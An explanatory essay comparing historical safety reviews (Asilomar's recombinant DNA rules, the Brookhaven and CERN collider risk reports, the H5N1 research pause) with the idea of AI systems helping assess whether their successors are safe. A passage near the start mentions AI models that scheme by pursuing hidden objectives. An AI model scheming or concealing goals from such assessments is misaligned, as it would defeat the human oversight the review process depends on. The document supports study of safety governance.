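# Safety reviews of experiments with worldwide risk, and what they offer for reviewing automated alignment research

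## What were these reviews, and why are they compared with automated alignment research?

A safety review is an organised examination of whether an experiment could cause grave harm, held before or during the experiment. Since the 1970s, scientists have held a few of these reviews because somebody feared harm to the whole world. These reviews covered microbes carrying foreign DNA, two particle colliders, and influenza viruses that researchers had altered to spread through the air between mammals. They are relevant to the newer decision of whether to let AI systems do the research meant to keep AI systems safe.

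In each case a small number of laboratories ran the experiments and everybody else shared the risk. The law does little to limit that risk. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the law professor Eric Johnson found that US law leaves federal agencies to decide for themselves whether their own experiments are acceptably dangerous. He contrasts them with the landowner in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, who brings something dangerous onto his land at his own peril because he must pay for any damage if it escapes. Nobody can pay for millions of deaths or a ruined planet, so such experiments are, in Johnson's phrase, "at everyone's peril". The prospect of a lawsuit therefore restrains no one, and any useful check has to come before the experiment.

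Such checks go back at least to the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), thinks this was the first catastrophe of the kind that anyone seriously examined. The Los Alamos physicists worked in wartime secrecy, so no outsider could question their answer.

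Automated alignment research is research on making AI systems behave as intended, done largely by AI systems. It already exists in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception, that benchmarks can measure. The more ambitious proposal is to let AI systems help establish that their successors are safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), sketches how this would work. One generation of agents works with human researchers to study the next and estimate the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then join the team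 that assesses the generation after them. Humans do a smaller share of the work with each generation.

Relying on that process resembles switching on a collider because neither can be tried safely first. Johnson points out that a company can test a drug on a limited group of people before selling it to everyone, but nobody can do the same with a collider when the worry is that it might end human life. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues note that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. They have to reason from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. In most sciences a later experiment exposes a bad inference, but here the mistake might come to light only after the developer had deployed the system, and by then it could be catastrophic. In both settings, somebody accepts an argument in place of a trial,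 and other people bear the consequences if the argument is wrong.

### The four cases

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They asked for a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of experiment, until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. The conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Its recommendations led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Harvard International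 Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*.

The collider reviews addressed the fear that collisions might create something able to consume the Earth. Candidates included a microscopic black hole and a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter on contact. In July 1999, Brookhaven, a US government laboratory in New York State, was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and the laboratory's director, John Marburger, convened a committee to review the risk (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Black Holes at RHIC?*). The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), found no reason to delay the machine. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a report on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which appeared in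 2003, and later an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), upheld the earlier finding that the collisions posed no danger.

The last case concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that passed between ferrets through the air. This was dual-use research, meaning that its results could be used for good or harm. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such work, wanted the journals to leave out the details. The researchers then paused their experiments, and the World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting in Geneva. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted the official statements in *Perspectives on Research with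 H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

The convenor, in the table below, is the person or body that ordered the review, picked its members and set its question.

| Case | Date | Feared harm | Convenor | Members | Outcome | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | February 1975 | Disease from altered microbes | Committee of biologists, after a call from a US National Research Council committee | About 150 scientists from around the world, with lawyers and journalists | Rules for containment (barriers, or weakened organisms, that limit an escape) | None of its own; NIH guidelines followed |
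| Brookhaven (RHIC) | July to September 1999 | Black hole, strangelet, or collapse of the vacuum to a lower-energy state | Director of the laboratory | Four physicists at US institutions | No reason for delay; RHIC started in 2000 | None; advice to the director |
| CERN (LHC) | 2003 and 2008 | As at Brookhaven, plus magnetic monopoles | CERN management | 2003: a panel that CERN called independent. 2008: five physicists, four of them at CERN | No danger; the LHC went ahead | None; advice to management |
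| H5N1 | Pause: January 2012 to January 2013. WHO meeting: 16–17 February 2012 | Pandemic after an escape or deliberate misuse | WHO, for the meeting; the researchers themselves declared the pause | 22 invited participants | A longer pause, with full publication to follow | None; voluntary pause, non-binding advice |

The label "international review of a single laboratory" fits these reviews only loosely. Asilomar concerned a whole field, and the scientists who came were largely the ones doing the work. Brookhaven's review concerned one machine, but the panel was American and the laboratory's own director had appointed it. CERN has many member states, but its 2008 group was largely internal. CERN says in *The safety of the LHC* that its Scientific Policy Committee, which had 20 external members, endorsed the group's report. The 2003 panel fits the label better, if one accepts CERN's description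 of it as independent.

The WHO meeting was international, with representatives from countries where the virus was circulating, but it dealt with experiments at two laboratories that were already over. Both lead researchers, the US institute that had funded them, and editors from the two journals waiting to publish took part, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

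### The pause of 2012 and the funding pause of 2014

Researchers declared the H5N1 pause themselves, on 20 January 2012, and meant it to last 60 days. It is often confused with an American measure that came almost three years later. The researchers wanted to give governments time to respond, as Scientific American reported in *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). They stopped experiments meant to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, along with any work on the H5N1 strains that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that did or funded such research said they would abide by the pause. Participants at a WHO meeting then asked for it to continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions, and it lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 of the scientists declared it over, as CIDRAP News reported in *Research moratorium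 on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). American rules were still unfinished, so work that depended on NIH money had to wait.

The later measure was a funding pause. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funds for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, here a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. The pause covered influenza generally and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that safety incidents at its own laboratories that year had prompted the pause. NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Relevant work under government contracts stopped, while the pause was voluntary for researchers with existing grants. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs.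 The government expected to end the pause within a year, once it had a new policy.

In 2012 the scientists called their halt a moratorium, and the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, used the same word for the 2014 measure. The two worked differently, which matters for anyone looking for a precedent. The 2012 halt relied on promises from researchers in several countries. In 2014 a funder used its control of the money, and it could only encourage laboratories with other funding to join in.

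### What a review consists of

Any review of this kind has six parts, even if the convenor never thinks about some of them.

- The question. WHO asked its participants what to do about the altered viruses and the unpublished findings, and told them that the wider debate was not the purpose of the meeting.
- The members, and how the convenor chooses them.
- The evidence. The physicists leaned partly on cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth and the Moon at great energies for billions of years. In Geneva the participants read the complete manuscripts under tight security.
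- The threshold, or how small a risk must be before the experiment may go ahead. Jaffe and colleagues, in the revised version of their report, declined to set one.
- The authority: what happens if the reviewers find a danger, and who can enforce it.
- The follow-up. CERN published an addendum in 2011 that compared its strangelet argument with the first LHC data. Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme by the time Johnson wrote in 2016, without a new safety assessment.

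### Judging a review when nothing went wrong

The work examined in the four reviews has not caused a worldwide catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the reviewers reasoned well. Suppose careful reviewers approve a harmless machine, and careless ones approve a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The Earth survives for certain in the first case and with probability 0.9999 in the second, so its survival favours "careful" over "careless" by a factor of only about 1.0001. Even if the careless reviewers had approved a 1 in 10 risk, the factor would be only about 1.1. Disasters that leave no survivors pose a further problem, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom discuss this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*

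Smaller disasters do leave witnesses, so experience is better evidence about them. Biologists later found that many of the 1970s fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, but that does not settle whether the people at Asilomar decided sensibly given what they knew in 1975. Most of us are bad at judging a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. Participants gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, although they understood that they had all the information the decision maker had. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated the effect with 692.

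It is better to judge the review itself, starting with the quality of its safety argument, meaning the evidence and reasoning from which the reviewers conclude that the experiment is safe enough. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) stresses that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, model or arithmetic may be wrong, and the chance of such a failure can be far larger than the calculated risk. Good reviewers therefore look for ways their own argument could fail. Jaffe and colleagues did some of this when they spelled out which assumptions about strangelets would make the cosmic-ray evidence useless, and they then rested their case mainly on theory.

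Independence is harder to get. Kent wanted the debate to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Brookhaven's review fell short of that. Johnson quotes one panel member calling the safety question "absurd" while the review was still under way. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, made a similar complaint about the WHO meeting, telling CIDRAP News that society should decide how safe is safe enough, rather than "experts who have a horse in the race". The people who best understand an experiment are often the ones who want to do it, and a review without them may lack the knowledge it needs. Their arguments may still be right, but their stake is a reason to have somebody else check those arguments and make the decision.

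None of these reviewers had the power to order a halt. The 1974 moratorium shows that scientists sometimes stop when colleagues ask them to, but they were free to refuse. The NSABB's advice on the H5N1 papers was also non-binding, and the journals published both in full after the board reversed its position.

The remaining test is how errors are handled, and Brookhaven's record is mixed. In the first version of their report, the panel described a result as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent pointed out that it amounted to a risk bound of about 1 in 10,000 for the destruction of the Earth. (A risk bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it.) The panel withdrew the phrase and refined the calculation, but the laboratory did less well. Kent knew of no attempt to have the experiment reauthorised on the basis of the revised report, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's web pages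 still directed readers to the old one. Critics' work needs checking too, since the 2004 journal version of Kent's own paper gave the figure as 1 in 5,000. Johnson repeated that number in print and later tried to derive it but could not, and Kent corrected it in 2015.

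## How did biologists pause and restart recombinant DNA research at Asilomar?

Biologists make recombinant DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so two pieces of DNA cut with it will join even if they come from unrelated organisms. To clone, or copy, a gene, a biologist splices it into a vector, a carrier such as a plasmid (a ring of DNA that can move between bacteria) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The vector takes the gene into a host bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The usual host in the 1970s was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that came from a hospital patient at Stanford in the 1920s.

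Much of the fear came from the choice of host, *E. coli*, which lives in the human intestine. People could imagine a laboratory strain settling there with a gene for botulinum toxin, for antibiotic resistance, or from a virus that causes tumours. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the scenarios that scientists discussed at the time. In one of the more elaborate ones, the bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss worried that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose would use up the roughage in people's food, causing more bowel disease. Berg told Grace that a mistake would be hard to undo, because microbes perpetuate themselves and "you can't make a local change."

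### From one cancelled experiment to a moratorium

Berg was the first to pause his own work. In 1971 his laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Yi (2025) traces the concern about this work to experiments planned by two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow. Mertz proposed putting the hybrid molecules into bacteria, and she described the idea at a summer workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he asked other colleagues what they thought, and that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

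*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes in detail what followed. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had to turn the conference's conclusions into rules. By his account, Berg first arranged a smaller meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, about the cancer viruses that laboratories already handled. The hundred or so participants found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

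Five months later, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. Baltimore (2022), who later helped to organise the Asilomar conference, recalls that people at the Gordon Conference began to imagine self-propagating plasmids with genes for toxins or cancer. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. With only half a day of the conference left, the remaining participants voted, in about half an hour, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted, by a smaller majority, to publish the request. Singer and Söll published their letter in *Science* that September, warning of hybrid plasmids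 or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

The Academy turned to Berg, who invited six colleagues to a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg remembered the geneticist Norton Zinder telling the group that if they "had any guts at all" they would ask people not to do the experiments. The letter they released in July sorted the work into three kinds:

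- Type I experiments would make new plasmids that gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have. The group asked scientists everywhere to defer these.
- Type II experiments would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The group asked for a halt to these too.
- Experiments linking animal DNA to plasmids or phages could go ahead, but scientists should "carefully weigh" them first.

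The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

Everyone complied, partly because the signatories were among the best-known people in molecular biology and were giving up experiments of their own. They had also asked for fairly little, and Grace notes that they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Some scientists thought it too short. Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own Type I work and arguing for tighter restrictions. Other scientists resented the request. Ephraim Anderson, who had investigated epidemics of intestinal infection in Britain, believed that the Americans had banned his long-standing research, because the version in *Nature* had dropped a word.

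The biologists deserve a good deal of credit for stopping before anyone had fallen ill, when it would have been more usual to wait for a first accident. The evidence of danger consisted of plausible stories, and the biologists were competing with one another for discoveries they expected to be important. (Four of those who went to Asilomar later won Nobel prizes by Fredrickson's count, which omits Brenner's in 2002.)

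### The meeting of February 1975

Berg drew up the invitation list. Fredrickson puts the attendance at about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, but his printed list of participants has slightly fewer foreign names, from 15 countries. Most of the foreign participants worked in Europe, and a few came from the Soviet Union, Japan, Canada, Australia and Israel. None worked in Africa or Latin America. A few participants came from companies, including Merck and General Electric, and a small panel of lawyers also attended. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended.

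David Baltimore opened the meeting by limiting discussion to the hazards of laboratory work. He excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the new methods in weapons. He also told the participants that if they failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

Agreement looked unlikely. The three working groups had approached their reports differently. The group on plasmids and phages wrote a long, cautious report classifying many kinds of experiment. When Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they had to admit they had little such experience. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood its deadline and wrote its report at the conference. The report was two pages long, and one page was a dissent by Andrew Lewis of NIH, who wanted no work with animal-virus DNA until theoretically safe vectors existed.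 The rest of the group moved towards his position a day later. The third group, on DNA from animals and plants, put every "shotgun" experiment, in which a biologist clones random pieces of an organism's whole DNA, into the highest hazard class. This dismayed people without access to the few laboratories equipped for such work.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions that the plasmid group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Watson had a point in a sense, since there was hardly any new evidence in either direction. The deadlock was broken by biological containment, the use of hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge, led a session on it. The idea was not entirely new, but it gave people who wanted to restart their work something they could build.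 A group of phage specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning.

The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained the legal consequences scientists and their institutions could face if an organism injured somebody, and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the rules. This gave the scientists a strong reason to agree on their own rules before they left. Berg later told Grace that some of the audience "blanched" and that the session changed the outcome.

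The organising committee wrote through the night and handed out a draft in the morning. It had hoped to avoid a vote because its members expected to lose. Brenner asked for one anyway, on whether work should continue with appropriate safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. Shortly after noon, Berg called for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he could not support wording he had not seen.

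The value of this consensus is open to dispute. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote, and some participants disliked the result. Still, nobody walked out, and the objections came from more than one side. Cohen and Watson thought the process too restrictive, while Lewis had wanted more restriction.

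### How the rules matched containment to risk

In the conference's short final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they did not try to put a probability on a disaster. They proposed that every experiment should include containment in its design, with the strength of the containment matched to the estimated risk. They wanted protection to start high and change as knowledge improved.

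They set out four levels. Each includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Physical barriers and laboratory practice | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are small and scientists can assess them accurately | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it is no more harmful than its parent | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones to follow |
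| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, cabinets for all transfers, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Noticeably less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | The harm to workers or the public could be severe | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory |

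Besides these levels of protection, the Asilomar summary statement listed experiments that nobody should do yet under any conditions then available. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The last column was the important innovation. Physical barriers reduce the number of organisms that get out, and a weakened host reduces the fraction of those that survive. If the two barriers fail independently, the reductions multiply. If a spill released a billion bacteria of an ordinary host, all of them might be able to live and divide. NIH later defined a grade of weakened host, EK2, in which no more than about one cell in 100 million should be able to preserve the cloned DNA outside laboratory conditions. The same spill would then leave at most about ten cells able to do so.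 A better host could therefore replace an expensive building, and Berg and colleagues allowed physical precautions to loosen as hosts improved. They also insisted that researchers test a weakened host before relying on it.

To see how the scheme works, suppose a biologist in 1975 wants to find the human gene for insulin and clone it in *E. coli*.

1. She begins with a shotgun experiment, cutting up all the DNA from human cells and putting random pieces into bacteria. Nobody knows what is in each piece. Berg and colleagues thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals, and from primates especially, was the likeliest to conceal viruses that infect people. The experiment therefore needs a moderate-risk laboratory and a host with a proven inability to grow well elsewhere. Such hosts were still under construction in early 1975, so she would probably have had to wait.
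2. She then finds the right clone and works out exactly what it contains. If it holds no viral DNA, much of the reason for concern has gone. She may now use an existing vector in the moderate-risk laboratory, or move to a low-risk one once she has a safer vector.
3. Pure DNA with a known function qualifies for a low-risk laboratory and ordinary vectors, provided it is not toxic. Here the definition matters, because "toxic" covers any substance that could disturb the metabolism of a person whose gut bacteria produced it. Insulin plausibly does that, so she probably cannot claim this exemption.
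4. Finally, she gets the bacteria to make insulin and wants to grow them in a large tank. If she accepts that the product could cause harm, anything above ten litres falls among the deferred experiments.

So one gene can require different levels of containment, depending on what the biologist knows about it, which host she uses and how much she grows. The same example shows how quickly the rules loosened as biologists gained experience. Grace notes that human insulin made by recombinant methods entered clinical trials in 1980.

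The approach also had weaknesses. The classes were based on educated guesses, and the multiplication works only if the barriers are independent and as strong as people think. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that his group had retested disabled *E. coli* of the type developed after Asilomar. Researchers had removed a gene the bacteria needed to make an essential nutrient, expecting them to starve in the wild. But ordinary *E. coli* contain the nutrient, and when Church's group broke some open, the disabled bacteria survived on what spilled out. An escaped strain would most likely have ended up in the intestine or the sewer, which are both full of ordinary *E. coli*.

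Grace also argues that the value of reducing the chance of escape depends on how much harm one escape would do. If a dangerous organism would otherwise escape about once a month, precautions that halve the chance would halve the harm when each escape causes only a brief stomach ache. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay that by only about a month. Graded containment therefore suits harms that are limited and perhaps repeated, while for the worst cases Asilomar relied on deferring experiments.

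### From a conference statement to NIH guidelines

On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They kept the statement's basic design, with four grades of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three grades of weakened host (EK1 to EK3), and still prohibited some experiments.

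Under this system, Hager, Chang and colleagues inserted DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a phage vector and cloned it in what they describe as an approved EK2 host (*Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates*, 1979). In 1974, Berg's committee would have classed this as a Type II experiment and asked them not to do it.

The guidelines were not law, but NIH could withdraw money from an institution that broke them. Because NIH paid for most of the research, this covered nearly everyone in American universities. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but by all accounts followed them, since they feared liability and could afford the precautions. It is harder to judge how well laboratories complied day to day. In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), a Harvard biologist predicted that laboratories would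 not follow many of the rules and in some cases could not. For example, every level of containment required control of insects and rodents, but the biologist's own building was infested with Egyptian ants that nobody knew how to remove.

The public argument became fiercer after Asilomar, although the scientists had hoped that their own rules would settle it. Congress and several towns, most famously Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered imposing restrictions, and Fredrickson counts about five years of recrimination.

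### Why NIH could relax the rules

Berg and colleagues had planned for revision. They called their classes interim assignments, proposed annual workshops to review them, and listed open questions: how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, whether foreign DNA helped or hindered them, and whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals. They asked for research on all of these questions before any large-scale use. They also noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such work and would need help from people who studied infection and the ecology of microbes.

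Biologists answered some of the questions by studying K-12 more closely. After decades in the laboratory, the strain cannot establish itself in a normal human gut, and infectious disease specialists came to agree that adding one piece of foreign DNA would not make it an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson dates the dismissal of that danger to a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Biologists also learned that microbes in nature constantly take up foreign DNA, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed.

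NIH also paid for direct experiments. In the best known, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's group tried to create something close to the feared event under controlled conditions. They chose the polyoma virus because it infects mice very readily, so mice should become infected if bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. The group cloned the virus's complete DNA in weakened *E. coli* and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection. The mice did not become infected.

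To interpret that result, the group needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA is without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at starting an infection. Its mean infective dose was still tiny, between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, stayed free of infection. People worried most about swallowing, but it appeared to be a poor route of infection even for bare viral DNA.

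These experiments were good evidence against one particular fear, but they tested only one virus in one animal. They could not show what would happen if the bacterium carried a toxin gene, in which case the bacterium itself would do the harm. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace cites, thought the few risk experiments NIH sponsored left some of the central questions unresolved. The general argument about K-12 probably changed more minds than the experiments did.

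NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, almost four years after the conference. It relaxed them further in later years, and by 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. By 2010 NIH had revised the guidelines nearly thirty times. This flexibility was one advantage of guidelines over a statute, as Singer had said in 1976 when she argued against legislation.

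People have since disagreed about whether the original caution was excessive. Watson came to see it as a mistake. Berg conceded that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but said it was sensible to be careful without data. Grace found no strong evidence that the world had been close to danger, but also no strong argument for safety that people in 1975 should have seen. Fredrickson would judge the caution without considering either the later safety record or the later benefits. Given what people knew in 1975, it was reasonable to delay research for months to better understand a possibly irreversible harm.

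The rules were designed to be tightened or loosened, but the history only shows them being loosened. It is harder to know what the biologists would have done if the evidence had pointed to greater danger. Grace thinks they could have moved many experiments up a class, but doubts they could easily have devised anything stricter than the highest class. It is also unclear whether they would have shut down a large part of the field over a moderate but unproven risk. Many of them wanted above all to avoid outside regulation, and a sizeable minority believed on principle that nobody should restrict science.

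### The narrow agenda

Charles Weiner, a historian of science, made the best-known criticism of Baltimore's decision on the first morning to exclude some topics. GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes him as writing that the conference focused on the safety of the new tools, "on the means, not the ends." Participants discussed how to clone a gene without an accident, but not whether anyone should alter human genes or what a hostile government might do with the technique.

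J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, makes a broader criticism of both Asilomar and the way people remember it. In the usual story, scientists see a new technology coming and identify its real dangers, and law and the public then react. Hurlbut argues that this gives scientists the authority to decide which possible futures deserve public debate at all. He thinks the harm occurs when a small group chooses the question, before anyone writes a rule.

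The organisers have answered the first of these criticisms several times. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that they had deliberately left out the wider applications, partly for lack of time and partly because those applications were speculative and far off, whereas the experiments were about to happen. Baltimore told Grace that they were well aware of the ethical problems but felt unqualified to settle them for everyone else. Both he and Berg believe the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. People who disagree about whether a bacterium will survive can still agree on what evidence would decide it. Grace mentions a later attempt at a similar process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the dispute was about values.

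The reply is persuasive about the ethics of human genetic engineering, which I would not expect a four-day meeting to have settled. It is weaker on deliberate misuse, which was neither remote nor purely a question of values. The plasmid working group said that military use might be the greatest hazard of all and asked for an international treaty to forbid it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens. Baltimore maintains that natural organisms are still the more promising weapons, and the scientists at Asilomar had no power over any army. But they could have put the working group's warning in their main statement, where governments would have read it.

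### Who was missing from the room

The other main criticism is that nearly everyone with a vote had a professional interest in the work going ahead. In a letter to the conference, Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Participants received the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it. *Dealing With Experts*, a later article in the group's magazine, argued that a scientist who moves quickly may gain publications, appointments and esteem, and so sees the balance of benefit and risk differently from most working people.

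The participants' own accounts give some evidence that this affected their judgment. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, who had made the original telephone call to Berg, described a "shade" that comes down over the eyes when the problem is one's own work, and admitted he would probably have rationalised his worries away if the experiment had been his.

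A broader membership might not have produced stricter rules. The conference was short of specialists in epidemics, gut bacteria and ecology, and some of those who did attend were the least worried people there. Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the discussion moved on too fast for anyone to absorb the implications. With more people like them, the conference might have reached in 1975 the conclusion that others reached at Falmouth two years later. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, regretted the absence of ecologists, who might have argued for stricter rules. The lack of outside expertise made the estimates of risk less accurate, and nobody could have known whether they were too high or too low.

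Public participation is a separate issue, because more accurate estimates would not have settled who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. Berg thinks the journalists' presence kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. But the journalists were there to report, and the people who would have caught any disease had no part in the decision.

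### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, brought 300 people from six continents to the same conference centre for four days. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the event, which the organisers named "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The agenda included much of what Baltimore had excluded, and one of its five themes was research on pathogens and biological weapons. Others were the combination of AI with biotechnology, synthetic cells, and how people imagine biotechnology's future.

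The remaining theme dealt with organisms meant for release, which the 1975 scheme handles badly. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, one of the theme's two organisers observes that the thinking that came out of the first Asilomar meeting equated physical containment with safety. That approach doesn't help with a genetically modified crop, which has to grow outdoors to be useful.

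The participants drafted separate texts, which they called entreaties, and issued no joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 entreaties were published. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, each needed at least 30 participants willing to sign it, about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty could be published without most participants' support. The entreaties vary widely and include a reflection on trust, Kong's *On Trust* (2025), and a video about shared stewardship from a group working on Indigenous biotechnologies.

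Critics still objected, despite the wider agenda and guest list. During the meeting, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals that came out of it (Center for Genetics and Society, 2025). A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter noted being one of only a few Africans there.

The comparison gives some support to the 1975 organisers' view that breadth destroys agreement, but too much else had changed to conclude that they were right. In 1975 the participants had stopped their own experiments and could not decently restart them without a decision, Berg had a deadline of noon on the last day, and NIH was ready to turn the result into conditions for its grants. The 2025 meeting had no halted research waiting on it and no funder committed to adopting its conclusions. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* reserves the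 name for a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues, a definition the 2025 meeting would not meet. It starts with only the 1975 case and ends with at least two, plus several contenders. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace also cites, suspects that even a real attempt would be harder now, because fields are larger, competition is more intense and commercial pressure arrives sooner.

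## How did Brookhaven conclude that its collider was safe?

Physicists built Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, to collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. They hoped to melt protons and neutrons into the quarks that make them up, and briefly recreate the hot matter that filled the early universe. In March 1999, an article about the collider in *Scientific American* alarmed some readers. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether a collision could make a miniature black hole that would consume the planet.

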